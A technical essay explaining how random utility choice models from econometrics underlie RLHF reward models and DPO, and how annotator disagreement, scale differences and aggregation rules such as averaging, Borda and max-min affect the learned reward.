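# Random utility econometrics and reward learning from annotators who disagree

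## How choice models turn comparisons into rewards

A random utility model describes statistically how people choose among a few distinct options. It assumes that each option has some utility for the person choosing, who picks the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility depends on things an analyst can measure, and the rest looks random to the analyst. Economists developed these models to forecast, for instance, how many commuters would ride a railway that had not yet opened. Developers of large language models use the simplest of these models, usually called Bradley–Terry, to convert human judgements about text into a score. They then train the language model to write text that scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

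In its usual form, this simplest model gives each option the same score for everyone and treats all disagreement as noise. But annotators also disagree because they want different things, and some are more careful than others. Transport and marketing researchers have worked on the same problem with travellers and shoppers for about fifty years. Whether their methods work for annotators depends on how the model turns comparisons into scores.

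### From one comparison to a probability

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One response is only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second. The record contains the prompt, the two responses and the winner, but not the reason for the preference or its strength.

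Call the responses A and B and write the annotator's utility for each as a systematic part plus a random term:

$$U_A = V_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad U_B = V_B + \varepsilon_B.$$

The systematic utility $V$ depends on the prompt and the response, and the random term $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. The annotator picks A when $U_A > U_B$, that is, when $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + V_A - V_B$. The probability of this depends on the distribution of the random terms, so different distributions give different choice models. Normal terms give the probit model, which has no closed-form choice probabilities. The logit model uses independent terms from the Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution, each of which falls below $z$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-z})$.

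The derivation takes three steps. First hold $\varepsilon_A$ fixed at some value $z$. The chance that A wins is then the chance that $\varepsilon_B$ falls below $z + V_A - V_B$:

$$\Pr(A \mid \varepsilon_A = z) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(z + V_A - V_B)}\right).$$

Next, average over the values $\varepsilon_A$ can take, weighting each by the Gumbel density $e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$. The two exponentials combine:

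$$\Pr(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z} \exp\!\left(-e^{-z}\left[1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}\right]\right) dz.$$

Finally, substitute $t = e^{-z}$. The integral becomes $\int_0^\infty \exp(-t[1 + e^{-(V_A-V_B)}])\,dt$, and so

$$\Pr(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}} = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}.$$

This is both the binary logit and the Bradley–Terry model with $V$ as the reward. With more than two options, the same steps give the multinomial logit, $e^{V_i} / \sum_j e^{V_j}$.

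Choice models use the Gumbel distribution mostly because it gives the integral for the choice probabilities a closed form. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, lists two useful properties: the difference between two Gumbel variables is logistic, and the largest of several is again Gumbel. *Binary choice*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL, gives a more substantive defence, which is that if the random term is the largest of many unseen influences, such as mood and experience, a standard limit theorem makes it approximately Gumbel. This defence is weak, because unseen influences might just as well add up, and sums tend towards the normal distribution. With two options, choosing Gumbel over normal errors makes little difference, because the logistic and normal curves nearly coincide once they have the same spread.

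### The missing zero and the missing unit

Adding ten to both $V_A$ and $V_B$ does not change the probability the formula gives, so choices reveal only differences in utility, not its zero point. In reward learning, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so an analyst can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the fit. A cooking answer that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 2.

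The unit is missing as well. Gumbel terms can be more or less spread out, and EPFL lecture notes write this with a scale parameter $\mu$: the variance is $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$ and the choice probability becomes

$$\Pr(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

The choice probability depends only on the product of $\mu$ and the utility gap. For example, A is chosen 73% of the time whether the gap is 2 and $\mu = 0.5$ or the gap is 1 and $\mu = 1$. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a weak preference with little noise from a strong one with more noise. The usual convention sets $\mu = 1$, which measures reward in units of the noise, so a reward gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. This is harmless for one person, but the noise may differ between people (scale heterogeneity), and so may the unit.

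Noise in annotators' choices also helps show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Choices without noise fix utility only up to an arbitrary increasing transformation, as Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* for consumers who maximise utility within a budget. An annotator who never wavered would therefore reveal only a ranking. Suppose instead that A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each result means odds of 3 to 1, and the logit model multiplies them, so A should beat C 90% of the time. But this measure of intensity depends on the assumed noise distribution as much as on the data. Probit gives 91% for the last figure, and a less conventional distribution could give a quite different result.

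### From rewards to a trained language model

RLHF usually begins with a language model that developers have already trained on example responses written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of model responses, and those comparisons train a reward model $r(x, y)$, a function that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number. Fitting means choosing the parameters that minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average over comparisons of

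$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. This is the negative log-likelihood of the binary logit. If the reward is a weighted sum of features that stay fixed, then, as Liu and colleagues point out, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on feature differences.

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observed that the logit log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum that a computer can find. That guarantee no longer holds for reward models when training also adjusts the network that produces the features. Reward models also have many more features. An econometric model of travel choice may use travel time, cost and a few other variables, while the internal representation of LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 dimensions.

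The last stage trains the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Maximising the fitted reward alone would push the policy towards responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

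averaged over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. For any one prompt the objective rearranges to $\tau \log Z(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It has the logit form itself: the trained model picks among responses like a chooser with utility $r + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and scale $1/\tau$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which runs over every possible response. Developers approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization.

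The lack of a fixed zero for rewards has no effect at this stage, because a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels between the numerator and $Z(x)$. The lack of a fixed unit does matter, because doubling all rewards while holding $\tau$ constant has the same effect as halving $\tau$, and the policy moves further from where it started. With a single reward function, a developer can correct for this by retuning $\tau$.

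Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, exploits the missing zero to skip the reward model. Solve the formula above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The intractable last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that enters the logit. The resulting loss depends only on the policy and can be minimised by ordinary gradient descent on the comparisons. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. But it still relies on the logit choice model, so any error in how that model describes annotators directly affects the policy.

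### Where the model came from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the random utility idea in 1927 while looking for laws of perception. In this model, a person draws a scale of values at random, then picks the option that scores highest on it. Thurstone used normally distributed random terms. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, started instead from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA). Luce deduced that each option has a positive value and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the total value on offer, which is the logit formula in other notation. Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block brought both ideas into economics and proved that every Luce model can be derived from some random utility model. Daniel McFadden then showed that if the random terms are independent and identically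 distributed, they must follow a Gumbel distribution to produce Luce's model.

According to the 1976 survey, at least three groups arrived at the multinomial logit separately, one of them working on bioassay. McFadden did not invent the formula, but his 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (published in 1974), derived it from an economic theory of how a population chooses. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, identifies this derivation as the breakthrough.

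In 1970, transport planners relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and predict the flow between two zones from their sizes and the travel time. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that such models had little to offer when someone proposed a rail line where there was none. A choice model can assign a utility to a line that has not been built, because it describes each option by its attributes. McFadden's team tested this approach on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, then under construction. The official forecast in 1973 gave BART about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, having overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

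Marketing researchers had the same need with products that are expensive to make and might not sell. The need is extreme in reward learning, because annotators have seen almost none of the responses the policy writes during training. Reward learning also relies on choices that people make because they were asked to, so its data is more like a market researcher's survey than a record of purchases.

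The two fields' terms correspond fairly well. In *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo tells students at Stanford that "utility" in choice modelling is "reward" in reinforcement learning.

| Choice econometrics | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Respondent, decision-maker | Annotator |
| Alternative | Response |
| Choice set | The responses shown for one prompt |
| Attributes of an alternative | Features of a prompt and response |
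| Systematic utility | Reward |
| Binary logit | Bradley–Terry model |
| Negative log-likelihood | Cross-entropy loss |
| Scale | Inverse temperature |

Some words can mislead readers because the two fields use them differently. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of "model", which means a set of restrictions that data could refute to an econometrician, but something closer to a simulator to a reinforcement learning researcher.

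### Three readings of the random term

The formula holds whatever $\varepsilon$ represents. It could be passing error, where the annotator misreads a response, gets tired, or is in an odd mood, and might answer differently an hour later. Psychologists have tended to think this way, treating choice as inherently random. Economists in McFadden's tradition hold that each person's choice is fully determined and looks random only because the analyst lacks information. If the missing information is about the person, $\varepsilon$ represents a stable taste, such as an annotator's constant dislike of hedged answers, that the data do not show. If it is about the options, $\varepsilon$ represents missing features. The annotator knew that Zuma had left office, for example, but the reward model's features may not capture that fact.

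Suppose each annotator judges one pair of responses, and the longer response wins 75% of the time over a large batch of pairs. Everyone might prefer the longer response but choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Three quarters of annotators might always prefer the longer response, while the rest always prefer the shorter one. Or everyone might pick the accurate response, which happens to be the longer one in three quarters of pairs. A reward model with length as its only feature fits the same reward gap between the longer and shorter responses in all three cases, $\log 3$ or about 1.1. The first two cases illustrate McFadden's general point that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utility functions, each asked once. Asking each annotator again would distinguish these two cases.

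| What lies behind the 75% | Same annotator judges the same pair twice | Two annotators judge the same pair |
|---|---|---|
| Passing error | agree 62.5% of the time | agree 62.5% |
| Stable taste | agree always | agree 62.5% |
| Missing feature | agree always | agree always |

The right response to the 75% depends on its cause. If it reflects error, the minority votes are mistakes and the policy should always write the longer answer. If it reflects taste, that policy would leave a quarter of people worse off, and the reward difference of 1.1 describes how the population splits, not how strongly anyone prefers either answer. If accuracy was the missing feature, training on this reward will teach the policy to pad its answers, which benefits nobody.

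Stable tastes can also produce patterns that no single reward function fits. If three equal groups rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each person is consistent, and a random utility model that mixes the three rankings equally reproduces these shares exactly. A logit with one reward per response cannot, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. If each pair is compared equally often, its best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. The standard econometric way to handle differences in taste is to let the coefficients vary across people, as the mixed logit does.

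Real annotation data surely contain all three kinds of randomness, in proportions that vary from pair to pair. In McFadden's example, a choice between a bicycle and a pony depends on a lasting taste for machines or animals, whereas a choice between two bicycles that differ in colour and trim depends on small residual effects. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that the random part of utility is unlikely to be independent of the systematic part, and that its variance is unlikely to stay constant between people or even within one person. As Koyejo remarks, most applications in machine learning nonetheless pool the choices of all individuals into one model. Pooling discards the record of who made which choice, so stable taste cannot be distinguished from passing error.

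## Choosing what the learned reward should measure

Pooling annotators' choices into one reward model is a mistake only if the result differs from what the developer wanted to learn. McFadden's team could compare its forecast with the number of people who rode the trains, but nobody observes "what the population prefers" as a single number. A developer therefore has to choose a target before asking whether the fitted reward comes close to it, and more data would not settle that choice. Liu and colleagues list it among the statistical challenges of RLHF, asking whether the target should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility or a robust aggregate.

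### The candidates

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that show how far the candidates can differ. In the first, 90% of people slightly prefer response B, giving it utility 1 and response A 0.5. The other 10% find B offensive and give it −10 and A 0.5. The second example concerns the length of a summary. A third of people give a long summary utility 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third give a short summary 4, a medium one 1 and a long one 0. The last third give a medium summary 1 and the others 0.

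| Target | Offensive response | Summary length |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | A | short or long, tied |
| Majority or Borda ranking | B | medium |
| Utility of the worst-off group | A | medium |
| Separate reward for each group | B for the 90%, A for the rest | each group's favourite |

Average utility is the usual benchmark in work on annotators who disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses it because it matches welfare analysis in economics and reduces to the ordinary RLHF objective when everyone has the same preferences. Average utility lets a strong dislike outweigh many mild preferences, as in the first example, so using it requires some way to measure how strong preferences are.

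Majority and Borda rankings don't need one, since every comparison counts as one vote. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating a response drawn from the comparison set, and pooled reward models tend to rank responses in this order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. Critics reply that it favours bland ones. Shirali and colleagues describe the medium summary's win as the promotion of mediocrity, though someone who wanted a compromise could see it more favourably. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as in the earlier case of three groups with rotated rankings. As a remedy, Halpern and colleagues describe a maximal lottery, which is a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. In that cycle, it would use each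 response a third of the time.

Keeping a separate reward for each group avoids the compromise. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues for this with 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, divided equally among those who prefer concise, detailed and technical answers. The simulation illustrates the argument clearly, but the three groups were built into it, so it gives no evidence that real annotators divide this way. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a single policy anyway: the developer may not know which type of user is asking, and a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects instead that methods built for diversity can still select one response to a prompt when several may be acceptable.

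The philosopher John Rawls held that people who did not know what position they would have in society would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin or max-min. A method called MaxMin-RLHF uses this rule to train language models. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is a milder egalitarian rule. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone utility 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first response has higher Nash welfare because 2 × 2 exceeds 3 × 1.

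### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The standard defence of adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three conditions:

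1. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, so that the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted mean of the values of its outcomes.
2. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys it too.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (the Pareto condition).

Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The Pareto condition makes the overall value of a lottery depend only on the list of individuals' expected utilities. If a fair coin toss determines which of two lotteries is played, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two lotteries, and by the first condition so is the overall value. A rule that always takes midpoints to midpoints must be a weighted sum plus a constant,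 and the Pareto condition rules out negative weights.

Harsanyi also argued, as Rawls later did, from what a person would choose without knowing who they would be, but he used standard decision theory instead of maximin. A person with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise expected utility, which is the average utility over people.

Peter Diamond objected to the conditions in 1967, arguing that tossing a coin between two people can be fairer than favouring one of them outright, even though expected utility theory treats the options as equally good. The same issue arises in the summary example, where always writing long summaries, always writing short ones and alternating between them all yield the same average utility, but only alternating gives both camps something. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, about combining people's goals into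 one goal for an AI, instead recommends giving up any added term for equality, because intuitions about sharing out good things may not apply to sharing out utility. That is a fair warning about goods with diminishing returns, but it doesn't answer Diamond's objection, which is about people's chances.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but questioned what its utilities measure. The utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one.

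Even if Greaves is right, the reply is less helpful for reward learning, because annotators compare definite responses and never gambles. Aouad and colleagues, who cite Harsanyi in support of average utility, concede in a footnote that their utilities are not over lotteries. The logit model instead infers the strength of a preference from noise in the choices, and the result can differ greatly from what gambles would show. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose either correction nearly every time, so the logit model assigns both a similar, large reward gap. Yet most people would surely accept a guaranteed spelling mistake to avoid even a small chance of the dangerous advice. Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging the utilities that such gambles would reveal.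 A developer who applies it to logit rewards must assume that those rewards measure the same thing.

### Does the mathematics rule out max-min?

Shirali and colleagues defend averaging rewards across user types without appealing to lotteries. Their Proposition 3.1 covers rules that combine all user types' rewards for a response into one number. They conclude that if such a rule orders responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choices, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. They treat equal weights as the natural case because unequal weights would need a strong justification. Max-min and Nash welfare are not affine, so the proposition excludes both.

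The proof uses the missing zero: the data cannot rule out a shift of all type $u$'s rewards by a constant $c_u$. Write $\mathbf r$ for the list of all types' rewards for a response, $\mathbf c$ for the list of constants and $f$ for the combining rule. If a shift is to leave the trained policy unchanged, it must raise every response's combined reward by the same amount:

$$f(\mathbf r + \mathbf c) = f(\mathbf r) + h(\mathbf c).$$

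Setting $\mathbf r = 0$ gives $h(\mathbf c) = f(\mathbf c) - f(0)$. So $f - f(0)$ is additive, and any continuous additive function is linear.

This version requires the policy to stay the same, which is slightly stronger than the proposition as worded. The exponential of the average is not affine, and it ranks responses exactly as the average does, whatever the constants are. But it changes the gaps between rewards, and the policy depends on those gaps under a KL penalty.

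The problem with max-min is that its selection can change when nobody's choices do. In the summary example, adding 5 to every reward of the people who like long summaries and of those who like medium ones changes nobody's choices. But the lowest utility that any group gets from a short summary is now 4, against 1 for a medium summary and 0 for a long one, so max-min switches from medium to short. Average utility rises by the same amount for all three lengths, so it ranks them as before.

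So the proposition shows that comparisons alone are not enough to identify who is worst off, not that caring most about the worst-off is wrong. The objection disappears if annotators' rewards share a common zero. Aouad and colleagues assume one, an "outside option" worth zero to everybody. If that option were a refusal to answer, and annotators compared other responses with it, a developer could maximise the smallest gain over a refusal that any annotator receives. Adding a constant to all of an annotator's rewards would not change those gains. Shirali and colleagues note in a footnote that Borda falls outside their proposition because it scores a response using the rewards of other responses, and max-min over gains falls outside it for the same reason. But it requires the moral judgement that a refusal is equally bad for everyone, which is doubtful when one person asking about a contract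 is a lawyer and another cannot read it.

A modelling assumption can also set the zero point of utility without anyone noticing. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to optimise any social welfare function when utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Without a constant term, that sum is zero for any response whose features are all zero, so the model gives every annotator the same zero point, which may or may not mean anything to them.

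### A careless annotator counts for less

Comparing options by average utility doesn't require knowing each person's zero point, but it does require knowing how their units compare. If choices determined neither, rescaling one person's utilities could reverse any average comparison on which that person disagreed with the others. Proposition 3.1 avoids this because its model assumes that everyone's choices contain equally large noise. Aouad and colleagues assume the same, and so does *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), which gives every annotator Gumbel noise with one common scale. This assumption determines how much each person counts in the average.

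Suppose annotator $i$ has utility $u_i$ and scale $\mu_i$. With unlimited data from that annotator and the noise set to its standard size, the fitted reward is $\mu_i u_i$, up to a constant. The average of the fitted rewards is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mu_i\, u_i(y),$$

in which more consistent annotators carry more weight. Say a careful annotator with scale 2 prefers A by one unit, and a careless one with scale 0.5 prefers B by two units. Their fitted reward gaps are 2 in favour of A and 1 in favour of B. The average now favours A, although the annotator who prefers B cares twice as much.

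However, the choices identify only the product $\mu_i u_i$, so "cares twice as much" must be defined using something other than the choices. Estimating each annotator's consistency separately would not be enough without a convention for which part of the product is the utility.

Asking for scores instead of choices doesn't give annotators a common unit either. *PEBS* (2026), a study of how to calibrate reward models to individual raters, notes that some annotators spread their scores across a 0–100 scale, others cluster them, and their baselines differ. A developer could rescale each annotator's utilities so that their least preferred response scores 0 and their most preferred scores 1. This may be a reasonable way to treat annotators equally, but it doesn't measure how much they care, because someone who barely cares gets the same range as someone who cares a great deal.

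### Money, and what might replace it

Economists get around differences in consistency by expressing utility in money. Suppose a traveller's systematic utility falls by $\beta_i$ for each extra minute and by $\lambda_i$ for each extra dollar of fare. A logit fitted to that person's choices returns both numbers multiplied by $\mu_i$, and the ratio removes it:

$$\frac{\mu_i\beta_i}{\mu_i\lambda_i} = \frac{\beta_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

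If the fitted coefficients are 0.04 per minute and 0.20 per dollar, the traveller would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 to save an hour. A less careful traveller with the same tastes might have coefficients of 0.02 and 0.10, which give the same value of time. Money is the numeraire here, the attribute in whose units the analyst values all the others, and $\lambda_i$ is the marginal utility of money.

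Dividing by $\lambda_i$ also changes how much each person counts. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person, who will therefore pay more for the same improvement in well-being, so adding up dollar values gives that person more weight. Economists accept this or correct for it with income-based weights, but they at least know that the distortion favors the rich.

Ordinary annotation provides no price coefficient to divide by, because neither response has a price and annotators earn the same whichever one they choose. Whitfill and Slocum added a price by asking labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five labelers, who reported taking roughly 6–10% longer than with plain comparisons. In one test, labelers also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed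 on only three prompts. Training with the payment figures favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. So the amounts carry information about which improvements matter most to a labeler.

The dollar amounts are much less useful for comparing one labeler with another. The payments were hypothetical, so labelers may have exaggerated them. The error would cancel if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, but there is little reason to expect that. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler no matter how much that labeler has already spent. The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. That holds for one person's preferences, and they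 say their target is a single preference, the developer's. But when rewards are averaged over people, the division removes the common unit that money was supposed to provide.

The reward could also be measured in waiting time, since transport researchers already estimate how people trade time against money. An annotator could choose between a weaker answer now and a better one in thirty seconds. But someone paid by the hour loses nothing by waiting, and unpaid users differ in how busy they are, so this measure would give more weight to the preferences of people with time to spare, much as a measure in money gives more weight to those of the rich.

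A numeraire has to be something that everyone wants more of, or that everyone wants less of. Response length already varies in every preference dataset, but it doesn't meet this requirement because some people like long answers and others like short ones. Dividing by the value of an extra word gives a positive number for someone who likes long answers, a negative number for someone who likes short ones, and an enormous number for someone who hardly cares about length.

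Halpern and colleagues mention a cheaper signal, the time an annotator takes to decide, which can indicate how strong a preference is. But decision time also depends on how fast the annotator reads and how hard the pair is to compare. Of these options, real payments with an explicit correction for income look the most defensible, though the data would be expensive to collect.

### When a label is not a report of taste

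All of these targets assume that an annotator's choice expresses what that person wants. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that annotators may instead be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, or giving evidence about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The wording of the instructions can influence which role annotators take. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extending the designers' judgement, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests giving evidence about other people.

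| Reading | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people likely to judge as the designers would | noise | majority label, which designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | people with relevant knowledge | someone is mistaken | majority label, if annotators are reliable |
| Evidence about community views | a representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | the division of opinion being estimated | share of votes |
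| Authority | a random or representative sample | a dispute to settle fairly | majority rule as a starting point |

Average utility is the wrong target for the first two rows. If most annotators believed that Jacob Zuma was still South Africa's president, a reward model should not learn to agree with them, however strongly they felt. Condorcet's argument for majority voting on facts is that if annotators err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as more annotators vote. The authority reading justifies majority rule differently. According to Coyne, people who lose a vote are often thought to have reason to accept the result, especially if they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them.

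Coyne's distinction also affects how objectionable it is to give careless annotators less weight. Giving erratic annotators less weight is sensible if they are witnesses to a fact, although a person can be consistently wrong. But if they are representatives, it reduces people's influence because they were tired or read slowly.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic concern that some annotators answer without having a preference, and others form a weak one because the task demands it. Their labels contain no utility to average and no minority view to protect. The paper does not claim that all labels are like this, and holds that researchers still lack tools to identify the ones that are.

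Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each according to what disagreement on it reflects. For the South Africa question, a developer could ask informed annotators who the president is, or look it up. Whether a correct answer should also advise the user to check a recent source is closer to a matter of taste, and the developer has to choose whether to serve the average user or the worst-off one only for that part.

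## What one pooled reward model estimates when annotators differ

Suppose a developer has chosen average utility as the target and fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. The fitted reward can still favour the response with the lower average utility, however much data the developer collects. The following case adapts an example from Aouad and colleagues. Response B answers a question plainly, and response A is the same answer with two jokes added. Relative to B, 70% of people value A at +1 and the other 30% value it at −4. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B is better on average. But A wins this share of comparisons:

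$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517.$$

To reproduce 51.7%, the pooled model has to score A above B by log(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07. A policy trained on that reward would learn to tell more jokes.

The pooled model would still rank A above B if the 30% disliked jokes even more, because they already choose B 98% of the time. Even if they never chose A, A would win 51.2% of comparisons and its pooled reward would be about 0.05 above B's, no matter how far A's average utility fell.

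### An average of logit curves is not a logit curve

Suppose the number of jokes can vary, and each joke is worth 0.5 to the 70% and −2 to the 30%. Each result is compared with the plain answer.

| Jokes | Average utility | Wins if everyone had the average utility | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 37.8% | 51.7% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 61.7% |

The actual share first dips below half and then rises. A logit curve with one coefficient per joke can only rise or fall throughout, so none fits this pattern. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models.

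The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when utility gaps are small, averaging people's choice probabilities gives about the same answer as averaging their utilities first, and one joke correctly loses. As the gaps widen, the minority's probability of choosing the jokes nears zero and can fall little further, while the majority's keeps rising.

Choices between only two responses can't reveal the problem, because some reward gap will match any single win rate. With a third response, the problem shows up as a majority cycle: the plain answer beats one joke 52.9% of the time, one joke beats two jokes 52.9% of the time, and two jokes beat the plain answer 51.7% of the time. This cycle resembles the one with three rotated rankings but needs only two kinds of people.

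When no reward matches the data, the fit still converges. White (1983), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum likelihood under a wrong model approaches a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. The limit is the member of the model family closest to the true choice probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence. More data brings the estimate closer to that limit, but not to average utility. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, saw this in simulations and in a dataset of choices between rewards at different dates, where differences between people kept the error of the estimator that used only choices from falling below a certain level.

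### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

For one prompt, the limit has a simple description. Suppose both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution $D$, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of comparisons with $z$ that $y$ wins. Let every response have its own reward, with no restriction from features. With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

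Raising $r(y)$ slightly changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ is the same increasing function for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher reward. The fitted model matches each response's overall win rate, even when it mispredicts the win rates for individual pairs of responses.

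Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought this result into RLHF. Papers on the subject usually credit them with it, but the mathematics is older. Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, though these early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues added an account of what happens under "hidden context", their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as an annotator's identity.

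They also explain how the Borda count treats strength of preference. If each person always picks the response they like better, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's personal rankings. Average utility adds up how much people like the response, whereas the Borda count adds up how many alternatives they like less. Someone who would be badly hurt by a response and someone who finds it only slightly worse than the alternatives both rank it last, so the Borda count treats them the same.

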